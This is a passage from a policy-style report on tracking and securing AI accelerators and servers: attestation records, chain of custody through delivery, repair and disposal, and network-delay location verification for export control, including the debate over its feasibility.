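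The NIST guide recommends checking the signed list when a machine arrives, while it is still on an isolated network, and repeating the check during use. The US National Security Agency also advises agencies with national security systems to test machines before accepting them, according to SoS-VO's *NSA Releases Guidance on Acceptance Testing for Supply Chain Risk Management*.

Diamond and colleagues tested the repeat checks by simulating swaps. They gave the checking tool a component file from another machine, then the wrong certificate, and both checks failed as they should. In another test, they changed the hardware of a virtual machine, and the monitoring system detected the change. These results show that the comparison works when parts report accurately, but they provide little evidence about how it would perform against a determined attacker. Diamond and colleagues caution in the guide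 that the project was not an attempt to break the system.

A legitimate repair causes the same mismatch as a theft, so someone has to sign a record of the new part. One method in the NIST guide is a delta certificate, in which the owner signs a statement of what changed and links it to the manufacturer's original list. Together, these statements form a chain that accounts for every difference between the server as built and its current state. For the Dell server in the project, a Dell technician instead generated a new list, which Dell signed. Owners should decide before the first repair who will record and sign for changes. Dell warns that, for its PCs, it doesn't support component verification for parts added after the machine leaves the factory.

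The problem grows when a rack works as one machine. At the Confidential Computing Summit (2026), an Nvidia session covered the challenge of attesting the dozens of GPUs, processors and switches in a Vera Rubin rack as a single system. Nvidia's list of result fields already includes an optional field for a GPU's connections to its switches. This field could help show that accelerators are wired together as well as genuine.

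### An enrolment record for one server

Enrolment is the first full check of a machine, and the owner compares every later check with it. Suppose a company receives a training server with eight accelerators, two network cards and eight drives. Three months later, accelerator 5 fails and a technician replaces the board that carries it. The table shows the record before and after the replacement.

| Field | At enrolment | After the repair |
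|---|---|---|
| Asset number | TS-0417 | Same |
| Server identity | Certificates of the TPM and the management controller | Same |
| Factory component list | Signed by the manufacturer; matches the parts found | Same; kept as the starting point |
| Signed changes | None | Change 1: accelerator 5 replaced, with date, technician and approver |
| Accelerators 1–4 and 6–8 | Unique identifier, identity certificate, model and slot of each | Same |
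| Accelerator 5 | Identifier ending 7C21 | Identifier ending B09E, with its own certificate |
| Accelerator software | Approved firmware and driver versions; debugging off | Same, after an update to the new board |
| Network cards | Serial number, certificate and slot of each | Same |
| Drives | Serial number, slot, certificate if available, and whether each has held weights | Same drives; contents brought up to date |
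| Last full check | 3 March, passed; signed result on file | 9 June, passed; new signed result on file |
| Place | Building 2, hall B, rack 14, position 6 | Same |
| Responsible person | Hall B operations manager | Same |
| Tier | Weights | Same |

The technician should run a full check just before opening the server and another just after closing it, so that any change between the two must have happened during the repair. The second check is largely meant to confirm that most of the record has stayed the same. If accelerator 5 was repaired but accelerator 3 also has a new identifier, either the paperwork is wrong or someone used the repair to steal accelerator 3.

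The company compares the new accelerator's identifier with the one the supplier gave for the shipment, because any genuine board can pass attestation, including a stolen one. The old accelerator gets a separate record because it may still have value for computing or spare parts. It stays in the compute tier until the company has proof of what happened to it. If it later attests from a stranger's server, the report goes to whoever runs that check, so the company may never hear of it. The company would need the manufacturer to watch for the identifier.

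Other repairs change more of the record. In many designs the eight accelerators share a carrier board, and replacing the whole assembly changes all eight identifiers. A new motherboard usually brings a new management controller and perhaps a new TPM, which leaves nothing to anchor the old component list. The simplest solution is to enrol that server again and link the new record to the old one.

An owner can also add its own identity to a device. The Open Compute Project's specification allows a buyer to issue its own certificate for a device's key on receipt, and Nvidia says its ConnectX-9 network card has spare slots for a customer's certificates. The manufacturer's certificate shows that the device is genuine, and adding the owner's shows that the company also enrolled it.

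### When the attacker has the machine

All of this depends on the keys staying secret. In 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix demonstrated an attack called *TEE.fail*, in which someone with physical access and cheap electronics can extract keys from the protected environments of recent Intel and AMD processors, as SC Media reported. Two similar earlier attacks worked only on servers with an older type of memory. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying that TEE.fail also breaks Nvidia's GPU attestation, because Nvidia's confidential computing relies on the processor's protected environment.

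Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist attacks that require physical access, and neither plans a fix. That position is reasonable for cloud customers who mainly worry about remote intruders and dishonest administrators, but it is a poor fit for export control, where whoever holds the server may be trying to deceive the checker and can work on it in private for months.

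The researchers took keys from the processors, but a perfect copy of a GPU's identity would require the key fused into the GPU, so the attack doesn't show that anyone can clone an accelerator. Gu and colleagues don't analyze attacks that open the chip package, but note that these are difficult and likely to destroy the chip. An outside laboratory has also tested the H100's cryptography. Corsec, a consultancy that worked with Nvidia, reports in its notice *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* that the cryptography met Level 2 of the US government's four-level standard. Level 2 requires tampering to leave visible evidence, and the stronger physical protections begin at Level 3.

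How far to trust a pass therefore depends on who has had physical access to the machine. In an owner's own locked data hall, where cameras and colleagues make it hard to work on a server unnoticed, a valid signature from an enrolled accelerator is very good evidence of which chip produced it. Owners who release decryption keys to any machine that passes are more exposed to an attack like *TEE.fail* and should tightly restrict physical access. For an exported server in the hands of a suspect buyer, a pass is still useful, because faking it takes far more skill than moving a sticker. But an export authority would be unwise to accept it without occasional inspections, in which someone opens the server and runs the check on the accelerators inside.

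## Following hardware through delivery, the data centre, repair and disposal

A chip can prove its identity only while it has power and a connection. A training server has neither while it is in a crate, on a repair bench, in a storeroom or waiting to be shredded. Its owner then has to rely on physical evidence, such as a seal, a signature or a camera recording. The table follows TS-0417, the server from the enrolment example, from the factory to disposal.

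| Stage | Can the server report? | Control at the handover |
|---|---|---|
| Factory to carrier | No | The maker sends the owner the serial numbers, seals the crate and records the seal number; the driver signs for it |
| Transit | No, but a tracker in the crate can | Every new carrier checks the seal and signs |
| Arrival | Only after staff switch it on | Staff match the seal and serial numbers to the order, then run the full identity check |
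| In the rack | Yes | The installer scans the server and its slot, and a named manager takes responsibility |
| Repair on site | Not while it is open | The technician runs a full check before and after, and scans the old and new parts |
| Repair elsewhere | No | The owner signs a removal permit, staff take out the drives, and the repairer confirms receipt |
| Storage | No | Staff sign each item in and out of a locked room, and somebody else counts the stock |
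| Disposal | No | Two people wipe or destroy each drive and record its serial number; a buyer or recycler signs for the rest |

### From the factory to the loading dock

A chain of custody is a record of who held an item at each moment between two places. Each entry gives the time, the place, the serial numbers and the seal number, and both parties sign it. Both have a reason to check, because the driver wants proof that the crate left intact and the next carrier doesn't want to be blamed for earlier damage. For storage media in transit, NIST offers the option of naming a custodian, who may pass the job to someone else as long as it is always clear who the custodian is.

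A numbered seal shows that somebody has opened the crate, but it doesn't stop them. The receiver has to compare the seal's number with one that the factory sent separately, because a thief can break the seal and fit another. A seal also can't help locate a missing crate, so valuable shipments often carry a tracker as well, a battery-powered device with a satellite receiver and a mobile connection. The tracker reports its own position, so it locates the server only while the two are together. Hiding a second tracker deeper in the packaging costs very little compared with a $400,000 server.

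US authorities have apparently done much the same. Reuters reported in August 2025 that they had hidden trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they thought might end up in China. *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, published in The Citizen, describes a 2024 shipment of Dell servers with large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones in the packaging and inside the servers. The authorities track only selected shipments under investigation, and Reuters could not find out how often they do so.

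The report relies on unnamed sources, but a court document supports part of it. In a case against two Chinese nationals, an affidavit quotes a text message telling one of them to look carefully for a tracker on servers containing Nvidia chips. The message shows that the alleged smugglers expected trackers, but it does not show that agents had planted any. Two resellers in China told Reuters that they regularly search diverted shipments for trackers.

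A tracker is therefore most useful against a thief who has little time to search for it. A reseller who has the servers for a week can probably find the tracker, though the owner will still know where it stopped reporting. According to The Citizen, agents sometimes install trackers with only administrative approval, but a judge's warrant makes the results easier to use as evidence in a criminal case.

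At Microsoft's data centres, staff check each arriving item against its delivery ticket and scan it into the inventory. They inspect unscheduled deliveries and confirm that they are approved before allowing them into a computer room. Google keeps its loading dock physically separate from the rest of the building and has a guard present for every shipment (Wong, 2020, *One percent of Googlers get to visit a data center*). When storage media leave a Microsoft site, the carrier's staff must watch the receiver break the seal, which makes it harder to dispute later whether anything was missing on arrival.

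The next step, switching the server on, is easy to postpone, as Megaspeed's boxed servers showed. Even if the seal on a box is intact, the owner can't confirm which accelerators are inside until somebody opens it and runs the identity check. A sensible rule would set a deadline for the check, perhaps ten working days after delivery, and treat any server that has not passed by then as missing.

### Finding a server inside the building

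Many operators track hardware with barcodes, which a technician scans on each rack and server while walking the aisles. Google tracks the location and status of its equipment with barcodes and asset tags. A scan shows where a label was at one moment, so it misses anything that moves between scans and cannot distinguish a real server from a dummy with the right label. It also depends on the technician's honesty, since anyone can scan a sheet of copied labels at a desk.

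Radio tags can be read automatically. The cheap kind has no battery and draws power from a reader's signal to send back its number, so a reader at the door of a hall can register tagged servers as they pass. Metal blocks and reflects the signal, which makes tags harder to read in a room full of steel. A thief can also wrap the tag in foil, or peel it off and stick it inside the rack, where it will keep responding to readers after the server has gone.

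A company can use its network to locate a server without a label. A switch keeps a table of the hardware addresses that have recently sent traffic through each port, and the company's cabling record links each port to a slot. The server's baseboard management controller usually has its own port. If both connections drop at once, somebody has probably unplugged the server, or a switch has failed. However, this method only identifies the port that the server's cable is plugged into. A technician can move the server and reconnect it to the same port with a longer cable, which attestation does not detect. Another machine can also copy the server's hardware address, but attestation can detect that.

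Rack sensors can show whether somebody has opened a door, whether a slot is empty, and how much power each outlet supplies. Power is a good test for dummy servers, because a training server can draw around ten kilowatts under load and an empty case draws none. But a real server draws much less when idle, so a low reading only justifies a closer look. None of these sensors would detect somebody swapping one accelerator for another of the same model.

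Cameras show who was at the rack and when, but not what is inside a case, and nobody will watch months of footage without knowing which hour to look at. A theft may go unnoticed until the next count, so recordings have to be kept for longer than the gap between counts. Suppose a company counts its spare accelerators once a year and keeps footage for 90 days. If thefts are equally likely on any day, the company will have erased the footage of about three in four thefts before the count.

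The last chance to stop a theft is at the exit. Google uses metal detectors and cameras to prevent unauthorised removals from the data centre floor. *Data Center Controls*, a page by Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes doors that require people to badge out as well as in, and that sound an alarm if somebody doesn't. Badge readers only track people, and a metal detector reacts the same way to a stolen drive as to one with a permit. A technician with permission to remove one failed drive could put a second in the same box, so a guard has to open the box and compare serial numbers with the permit.

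### Making two records independent

Because these methods fail in different ways, a second one can catch much of what the first misses. Suppose a door reader misses 5% of the servers that pass it, and the network monitor misses 2% of disconnections. If these failures are independent, both systems will miss 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.1%, of removals. Adding a second method works for mistakes and opportunistic theft, but not against a thief who has prepared for both systems, so the owner should also make sure that no single person can alter both records.

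Records often lose their independence by accident. If the network monitor updates the inventory automatically, a stolen server may disappear from both. If the barcode scanner displays the expected serial number, a technician may press "confirm" without checking the label. The inventory should change only when somebody signs for a movement, and technicians should have to read the label before the scanner displays the expected number.

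Google gives the example of an alarm from a secure rack door combined with a signal that somebody has opened a machine's case, which together might count as a high-risk event that needs immediate action. Either signal alone could come from a faulty switch. Google also hosts servers in other companies' data centres, where it installs its own cameras, metal detectors and biometric readers in addition to the landlord's. An AI developer that rents space may not have the bargaining power to do this, but it should at least ask for the landlord's door logs. Microsoft keeps its entry and exit records so that investigators can check who was in the building when an item went missing.

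### Repairs, returns and spares

TS-0417 was repaired on site in June, which is the safest arrangement because the server stayed in the hall. If a server has to go elsewhere, the maintenance control in NIST's catalogue requires a designated person to approve the removal and staff to wipe specified information first. For a server in the weights tier, taking out the drives and keeping them is simpler. The permit should list the server, all eight accelerators, the destination and a return date. A server with no return date can be "out for repair" for years without setting off an alarm. AWS monitors the ownership, status and resolution of items under maintenance, which should prevent this.

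Failed drives are harder to deal with, because a drive may be too damaged to run a wipe command while its memory chips still hold the weights, and the warranty may require the owner to send it back. Microsoft says in one document that it erases or destroys failed drives before returning them to the manufacturer, and in another that it destroys failed data-bearing devices on the data centre campus. The two descriptions don't quite match, but under either one, no readable drive goes back to the manufacturer. A smaller company can get the same protection by paying for a warranty that lets it keep failed drives.

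Parts also move between servers. Microsoft's *Four pillars of a successful circular datacenter hardware program* (2025) reports that the company reused more than 3.2 million components inside and outside the business in its 2024 financial year. Technicians remove parts from retired servers, retest some of them and use those to repair servers still in service. An accelerator could therefore be used in several servers during its life, which is another reason to give it its own record.

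Spares are easy to steal because nobody notices one is missing until they need it. NIST's discussion of media storage describes a library where people check items out and return them, which would suit accelerators as well as drives. Somebody other than the storekeeper should count the spares and open a few boxes each time. When returning a part, the owner should ask the manufacturer to confirm the serial number of the part it received, since a courier's receipt only proves that a box arrived.

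### Wiping and destroying drives

The current US guide to wiping storage is Chandramouli and Hibbard's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), usually cited as SP 800-88 Revision 2. It replaced the 2014 edition in September 2025. NIST says the focus has shifted from hands-on decisions about wiping to a programme for the whole organisation. The new edition also covers how to establish trust in a vendor's own wiping methods. That trust matters because a drive's built-in erase command is the manufacturer's software, and the owner sees little more than a message that it has finished.

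The guide's methods fall into three levels, which Microsoft also uses. Clearing overwrites data with the drive's ordinary commands and protects against simple recovery tools. Purging makes recovery infeasible even in a well-equipped laboratory. Destruction does the same and leaves the drive unusable. Cryptographic erasure, the quick method that wiped the lost laptop, leaves the data recoverable if a copy of the key survives anywhere. Powerful magnets erase hard disks but not solid-state drives, so Microsoft has machines that punch pins through their chips.

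Removing the obvious drives from a server may not remove all its data. Microsoft's list of data-bearing devices also includes memory cards, storage on plug-in cards, memory modules that keep their contents without power, and security cards that hold keys. A technician preparing a server for sale needs a list of these parts for that model.

Google erases each encrypted drive in several steps, with two independent verifications, before the drive leaves its custody. If a drive doesn't pass, Google shreds it on site. Wong says staff lock up drives they can't erase until they can destroy them. According to ServeTheHome, a trade publication, workers pass drives into Google's shredding room through a two-way locker, so that only people authorised to work in the room can reach them. AWS keeps media that stored customer data under its control until it has securely decommissioned them. These are the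 companies' own accounts, given partly for customers' benefit, though outside auditors check some of the practices. AWS's auditors may interview staff about media disposal and watch the camera feeds.

Weights are probably easiest to steal from drives waiting to be shredded. These drives are off, may still be readable, and in a careless company have already been removed from the inventory. Each drive should stay in the inventory until it has been shredded. Shredding also destroys the serial number, so two people should scan each drive immediately before it goes into the shredder. NIST's catalogue has an option that requires two qualified people for wiping, partly to guard against false claims that it was done. Its suggested record lists who approved, performed and verified the job, the method and the time.

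For drives that have held unpublished weights, the best choice is usually cryptographic erasure followed by shredding on site. The owner loses only the drive's resale value. The accelerators are worth selling, and export rules still apply to them. Microsoft sells used components to approved buyers through an online bidding site, and some of its retired servers go to schools and training centres, according to Microsoft (2025). It calculates its overall rate of reuse and recycling from the weight in kilograms reported by the companies that take the material. This is a reasonable way to measure waste, but one missing accelerator would hardly change the total, so the owner also needs each accelerator's serial number and a receipt from its buyer.

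### When the counts don't match

Suppose a company's inventory lists 1,250 servers, but the network monitor detects 1,246 and a scan of the floor finds 1,248. These totals could mean that two servers are missing and two more are only switched off, but they may also contain errors that cancel out, so staff compare the three lists by serial number.

| In the inventory | On the network | On the floor | Servers | Innocent cause | Serious cause |
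|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 1,242 | No mismatch | A swap of parts inside the case |
| Yes | No | No | 3 | Repair, storage or disposal without an update | Theft or diversion |
| Yes | No | Yes | 4 | Switched off, or a faulty network card | A dummy in place of the server |
| Yes | Yes | No | 1 | Missing label | Server moved, or another machine using its address |
| No | Yes | Yes | 2 | New delivery that nobody has entered | Machine installed without permission |
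| No | Yes | No | 1 | New motherboard with a new address | Hidden device |

There are eleven mismatches, and three servers are absent from both the network and the floor. The three machines missing from the inventory had made the totals look better than they were. Staff first confirm that all three lists date from the same morning, since a server that moved between counts would create a false mismatch. They then work in this order:

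1. Cut off the three unlisted machines from any system that holds weights. An administrator can do this remotely in a few minutes while colleagues start on the next step.
2. Look for the three absent servers, beginning with any in the weights tier. Staff visit the empty slots, check permits, the storeroom and disposal records, and ask any repairer to read back the serial number.
3. Inspect the four silent servers, switch them on and run the identity check. A label on the case isn't enough.
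4. Follow the cable to the server that the scan missed.
5. Correct the inventory. Doing this earlier could erase the evidence of a theft.

The unknown address belongs to one of the four silent servers, which received a new motherboard on Friday, and this explains two of the mismatches. The two unlisted servers arrived the same day, but the installer did not enrol them. Two more silent servers are off for electrical work, and the last has a failed network card. All of them pass the identity check once they are running again. The server that the scan missed has lost its label, but it is in the right slot and also passes.

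One of the three missing servers is at the repairer's, and the repairer has confirmed its serial number. Another is in the storeroom, which the floor scan didn't cover. Nobody can find a permit for the third. The switch log shows that both of its connections dropped at 02:14 on Sunday, and the door log shows one person in the hall at the time. The company now has only one server to investigate and can start with the camera footage from around 02:14.

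## Checking a distant device's location by network delay

Door logs, floor scans and switch ports help an owner who has staff in the building. A manufacturer that has sold a server to a company abroad has no staff there, and the buyer may have a reason to lie about where the server is. From a distance, the manufacturer can only get messages from the machine. A signed message proves which accelerator replied, but not where it is. Timing the reply gives some evidence of its location, because no signal can travel faster than light.

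### Satellite signals and network addresses

Satellite signals seldom get into a data centre, so an operator would have to run a cable from a rooftop antenna and would then control the signal it carried. Ordinary GPS signals are also easy to imitate because they are not encrypted. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 survey by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites researchers who built a working GPS faker for about $200, and a University of Texas team who steered an $80 million yacht off course without setting off any warning on its instruments. Europe's Galileo satellites now digitally sign a civilian signal, which makes imitation harder, but an operator could still relay the genuine signal from an antenna in another country.

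A network address is even weaker evidence of location. The expired internet standards draft *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads* points out that a holder can easily fake it with a VPN or proxy. But sending traffic through another country adds a delay that the holder can't hide from someone timing the responses.

### Turning delay into distance

Light in glass fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Suppose a landmark server, a computer at a known place, sends a message to a device and gets the reply *t* milliseconds later. In that time the signals can have covered at most 200*t* km. They had to go out and back, so the device is at most half that distance away:

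distance ≤ 100 × *t* km

This limit assumes the signals travelled through ordinary fibre. Signals travel faster over microwave and laser links, and through hollow-core fibre, which guides light through air instead of glass. The strict limit uses the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 km per millisecond, and gives 150*t* km. It holds whatever equipment is used, but is harder for honest owners to satisfy. After some experiments with real ping times, IAPS estimated that a check based on the strict limit might fail to clear correctly located chips more than half the time.

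Both limits work in only one direction. The holder of a device can delay its reply indefinitely, which makes the device look farther away, but can't make the reply arrive before light could have carried it. A quick reply therefore proves that the device is near the landmark, while a slow one proves very little, since the device could be far away, on a congested network, or nearby with a holder who is stalling. The checker has to treat a slow reply as a failure to prove the location, not as proof that the device has moved.

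The timing means nothing if a different machine can send the reply. An ordinary ping has this weakness, because its reply contains no secret. *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* (2019) describes how attackers who speed up some ping replies and delay others can fake a location to within a few tens of kilometres of a chosen spot. A secure check needs the accelerator's signature, and would go roughly like this:

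1. The landmark creates a fresh random number, starts its clock and sends the number to the server.
2. The server's ordinary processor passes the number to the accelerator.
3. The accelerator signs it with its private key, and the processor sends the signature back.
4. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature.
5. The landmark repeats this, typically about 20 times, and keeps the shortest time.

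The random number serves the same purpose as in attestation. Network congestion can only add delay, so keeping the shortest time removes much of its effect. The landmark does all the timing, so the accelerator's clock doesn't need to be accurate.

The private key must never leave the accelerator. Most accelerators can't run the network protocol themselves, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an anonymous design document that draws on interviews with seven professors and has the same title as the IAPS report. The ordinary processor has to run the protocol for them, but it must be able only to relay signatures, not create them. If the processor could sign, the holder could leave it in Singapore and ship the accelerator to China.

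### A reply from Singapore

Suppose a landmark in Singapore receives a correctly signed reply in 4 ms. The accelerator is within 400 km, or 600 km at the strict limit. The nearest point of mainland China is about 2,200 km away, so the accelerator is not in mainland China. But it could easily be in Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore, where companies have built many data centres. It could also be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away.

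A second landmark can narrow the area. If one in Jakarta gets a reply in 11 ms, the fibre limit places the accelerator within 1,100 km of Jakarta as well as within 400 km of Singapore. That excludes Kuala Lumpur, which is nearly 1,200 km from Jakarta, but the strict limit of 1,650 km does not. Neither limit excludes Johor, because it is about as far from Jakarta as Singapore is. The 25 km between central Singapore and Johor's capital adds only a quarter of a millisecond to a round trip in fibre, and ordinary variations in network delay can easily exceed that.

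In practice, 4 ms would be a good result. The accelerator spends part of the measured time computing its signature, and each millisecond this takes adds 100 km to the fibre limit. Switches and routers add further delay. *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016) puts the extra delay at the edge of a network at about 5 ms, though a well-connected data centre may have less. Cables also rarely run straight. In an example from IAPS, a message travelled about 11,050 km from Moscow to New York, which are 7,500 km apart. The table shows how the Singapore result changes as these delays accumulate. The last row assumes that traffic goes through Hong Kong in both directions.

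| Conditions | Round-trip time | Fibre limit | Strict limit | Are mainland China and Hainan excluded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 4 ms | 400 km | 600 km | Yes |
| Signing takes 5 ms longer | 9 ms | 900 km | 1,350 km | Yes |
| The network edge adds another 5 ms | 14 ms | 1,400 km | 2,100 km | Only at the fibre limit, because Hainan is just under 2,000 km away |
| Traffic detours through Hong Kong | 66 ms | 6,600 km | 9,900 km | No |

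The accelerator stays in Singapore throughout. None of the answers is false, but the last one is useless.

The landmark can subtract the normal signing time from the measured delay, but this is safe only if the holder can't make the accelerator sign any faster. If the landmark subtracts 5 ms and the holder finds a way to sign in 1 ms, the 4 ms difference is enough to hide another 400 km. It is better to make signing fast and put landmarks close to the data centres, with direct connections to the networks that serve them. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a landmark very close to a device could locate it with very high precision. That might be enough to tell whether a device is in Singapore or Johor, provided that the accelerator signs in a small fraction of a millisecond and that somebody other than the holder guards the landmark.

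### Estimates that a holder can beat

Researchers usually calibrate their landmarks to get a more precise estimate than a physical limit can provide. The landmarks ping one another across known distances to measure the normal delay on each route. In the unsigned design, the resulting curve covers about 95% of these measurements. A round trip of 10 ms might then indicate a distance of 500 km instead of the theoretical maximum of 1,000 km. Experiments cited in the design had errors of around 100 km, one using 80 landmarks in Europe and another using 450 in the United States.

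Calibration assumes that the holder has an ordinary internet connection, but a private fibre line can be much faster than the routes used for calibration. A holder with such a line could answer from 900 km away in those 10 ms and appear to be within 500 km. Dorsey's claim in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026) that attackers can only add delay is therefore true of the physical limits but not of calibrated estimates. IAPS estimated the rent for a private line at $100 to $1,500 per mile per month, which is small compared with the price of a cluster.

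Extra delay can also mislead a system that estimates the most likely position rather than every possible one. IAPS cites a 2010 study in which attackers shifted a machine's apparent position by up to 1,000 km and had a 74% chance of avoiding detection. An export authority should therefore base its decision on a fixed time limit. For Singapore, it could accept any signed reply that arrives within 13 ms, which puts the accelerator within 1,950 km even if the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum, and investigate the rest. It can still use the calibrated estimate to decide which slower replies to investigate first.

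An attacker can also take over a landmark and report whatever times they like. IAPS cites research in which control of a third of the landmarks moved a device's apparent position by about 700 km. This makes it risky to put landmarks inside the country that the chips are supposed to stay out of, even though they would improve the map there.

Anyone who extracts an accelerator's private key can defeat the method by loading the key onto a cheap computer in, say, Singapore, which will answer every request promptly while the accelerator works in China. More landmarks won't help, because the computer with the key really is in Singapore. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, proposes recognising a GPU by small physical differences in its hardware instead of by a key. Their prototype re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. This is promising, but re-identifying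 a GPU is easier than resisting a holder who has studied its fingerprint and wants to imitate it.

### What the trials have measured

IAPS's 2024 proposal used real network times but did not test accelerators. In its example, the landmark is in Osaka and a chip sold to a Japanese company is in either Tokyo or Shanghai. Data-centre measurements gave a one-way time of 4.665 ms between Tokyo and Osaka. At the fibre limit, which IAPS used for both cities, that puts a chip in Tokyo within 933 km of the landmark. From Shanghai the one-way time was 24.24 ms, or 4,848 km, so the check could not rule out China and an investigator would have a reason to look further. At the strict limit, the Tokyo chip could be up to 1,400 km from Osaka, which is far enough to include Shanghai, so a cautious authority would also want a landmark in Tokyo.

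The same measurements show how unpredictable internet routes can be. The average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 ms, slightly longer than the 349 ms between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. The delay would still give a correct maximum distance on both routes, but treating it as a direct measure of distance would lead to large errors.

Some developers have since tried the method on Nvidia H100s. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration that used servers from the commercial service Google Cloud Run as landmarks, which suggests that getting started doesn't require a special network. The article gives no accuracy figures, however. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) favour the method, but their report, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, published by IAPS, describes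 the H100 prototype as rudimentary.

The most detailed recent measurements come from *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, the 2026 paper that also identifies GPUs by their memory timing. The researchers timed replies between rented machines and public reference points, then checked whether the times fit the provider's stated location and whether they also fit a set of false ones.

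| Rented machine | Reference points used | Tightest limit from one point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server in Sofia | 30 | 3,168 km | Excluded nine false locations, but not Reykjavik |
| Nvidia V100 | 167 | 298 km | Within 270 km of the stated site; excluded all 11 false locations |
| Nvidia B200 | 168 | 79 km | Within 44 km of the stated site; excluded all 11 false locations |

For the B200, the nearest reference point got a reply in 0.79 ms, which gives a limit of 79 km by the fibre formula. The V100's nearest reference point was farther away, so its result was less precise. In Sofia, the measurements ran outwards from the rented machine to a smaller set of points, and the timings alone could not exclude Reykjavik, about 3,700 km away. Having at least one reference point close by with a good connection seems to matter more than the number of points.

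These results are encouraging for the network half of the method. They are weaker evidence about accelerators, because in the B200 test the timed replies came from an open network port on the host machine, not from the GPU. The researchers combined the timings and the GPU's fingerprint in one record that shows whether anyone has altered it, but a dishonest provider could still have answered the network test in one country and run the GPU in another. The actual provider also had no apparent reason to cheat.

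In the B200 run, one of the 169 landmarks that responded returned an impossibly short time, probably because its owner had registered it in the wrong place. The researchers discarded it because it disagreed with all the others. With only three or four landmarks, such an error would be harder to spot and could wrongly suggest that an honest owner had smuggled the device.

Nvidia has built its own version. *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, a December 2025 Reuters report carried by The Standard, describes private demonstrations of software that measures delays to servers run by Nvidia. A company official said it would locate chips about as well as other internet-based services do. This standard is vague, since some of those services give only a rough guess at the country while others give a position within a city.

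### Machines that don't reply

Delay-based checking, like attestation, works only while a device has power and a connection, so it would have missed Megaspeed's boxed servers. A holder can also stop the check by unplugging the machine or blocking the landmark's messages. Even an honest owner has to change the firewall, which would normally block unexpected outside requests.

Some clusters have no internet connection, often because their owners worry about theft of data or model weights. The better an owner isolates a cluster, the harder it is to check its location remotely. A landmark inside the building could time the accelerators over the local network, but someone would have to carry its signed results out of the building and check that nobody had moved the landmark with the cluster. For most isolated sites, an inspection is simpler.

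Avellar and Grunewald propose picking chips at random and telling their owner to send them to a nearby US embassy or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. Staff there would check each chip and return it. The disruption should be modest, because operators already replace failed accelerators, at a rate of about 0.45% a year in one group of 1,056 A100s and H100s. A smuggler might fly one chip back from China in two days, but would find it much harder to keep meeting random requests across thousands of chips. The weakness is that embassy staff would have to recognise a good fake.

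A missing reply does not prove that a chip has been diverted, because there are many innocent explanations, such as a power cut or a change of internet provider. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends comparing results over hours or days before flagging a chip, and requiring owners to report when they sell or retire one. Without a reporting requirement, a smuggler can remove a chip from the checks by saying that it broke.

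### The dispute over feasibility

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed a bill that would require location checks on exported chips. It called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In July 2025, trade groups had asked Congress for a full review of technical feasibility before any mandate. They also wanted companies to validate the technology at global scale first.

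Supporters of the bill reply that this condition is circular, because nobody can test a system worldwide until somebody deploys it. *The Chip Security Act*, a page by CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the bill, cites the H100 prototypes and says a software update could locate chips to within about 50 miles (80 km). To guarantee that distance by the fibre formula, a landmark would need to receive a signed reply within 0.8 ms, including the time the accelerator takes to sign. In the B200 test, replies were this fast only without a signature from the GPU. Calibrated estimates might be accurate to 50 miles with slower replies, but they are easier to defeat.

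Nvidia's statements support the claim that the basic method works. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) reports that the company had acknowledged it could feasibly develop a system that sends limited data, including location. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who co-sponsors the bill, says that Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this" in private technical discussions, but never put it in writing.

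Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises the MIT Technology Review interview in which Foster gave this account. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it. Foster has an obvious interest in the answer, and the summary calls for some caution because it also refers to Huang's resignation as Nvidia's chief executive, although Huang testified to Congress in that role a few weeks later. Nvidia's actions are better evidence. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company's Fleet Intelligence requirement is meant to show where foreign neoclouds' GPUs are.

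Large operators have also tracked their own chips for some time. Reuters reported in May 2025, citing two people with direct knowledge, that Google tracks the location of the AI chips across its data centres for security. This shows that tracking works at scale in buildings that Google controls or can equip with its own sensors, whereas export enforcement has to work even when the building's operator is trying to defeat it.

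Cost is a weak objection. IAPS originally estimated that several dozen landmarks would be enough to show that chips were outside restricted countries, at a total cost of under $1 million over several years. Transformer cites later, higher figures of 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even the highest of these estimates is about a tenth of the value of one alleged $120 million smuggling order.

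Estimates of how soon the method could be ready vary more. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of as little as six months, and Avellar and Grunewald list it among the methods that could be ready in about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also rates its feasibility as high, but estimates two to four years and relatively low precision. The estimates may differ partly because they are for different uses. A check on a treaty between rival states would need to withstand much more determined cheating than a check on commercial buyers.

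The association's claim of "infeasible" is therefore hard to defend for a check that tells Singapore from Shanghai when the machine is online and its key is safe. The method is only partly "new", because researchers have estimated the location of computers from network delays for more than twenty years. The association's strongest objection is that the method is "untested". A convincing trial would time signed replies from accelerators at known sites in several countries, have some of the people holding the accelerators try to cheat, and publish the errors.

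## What chip makers and governments now require

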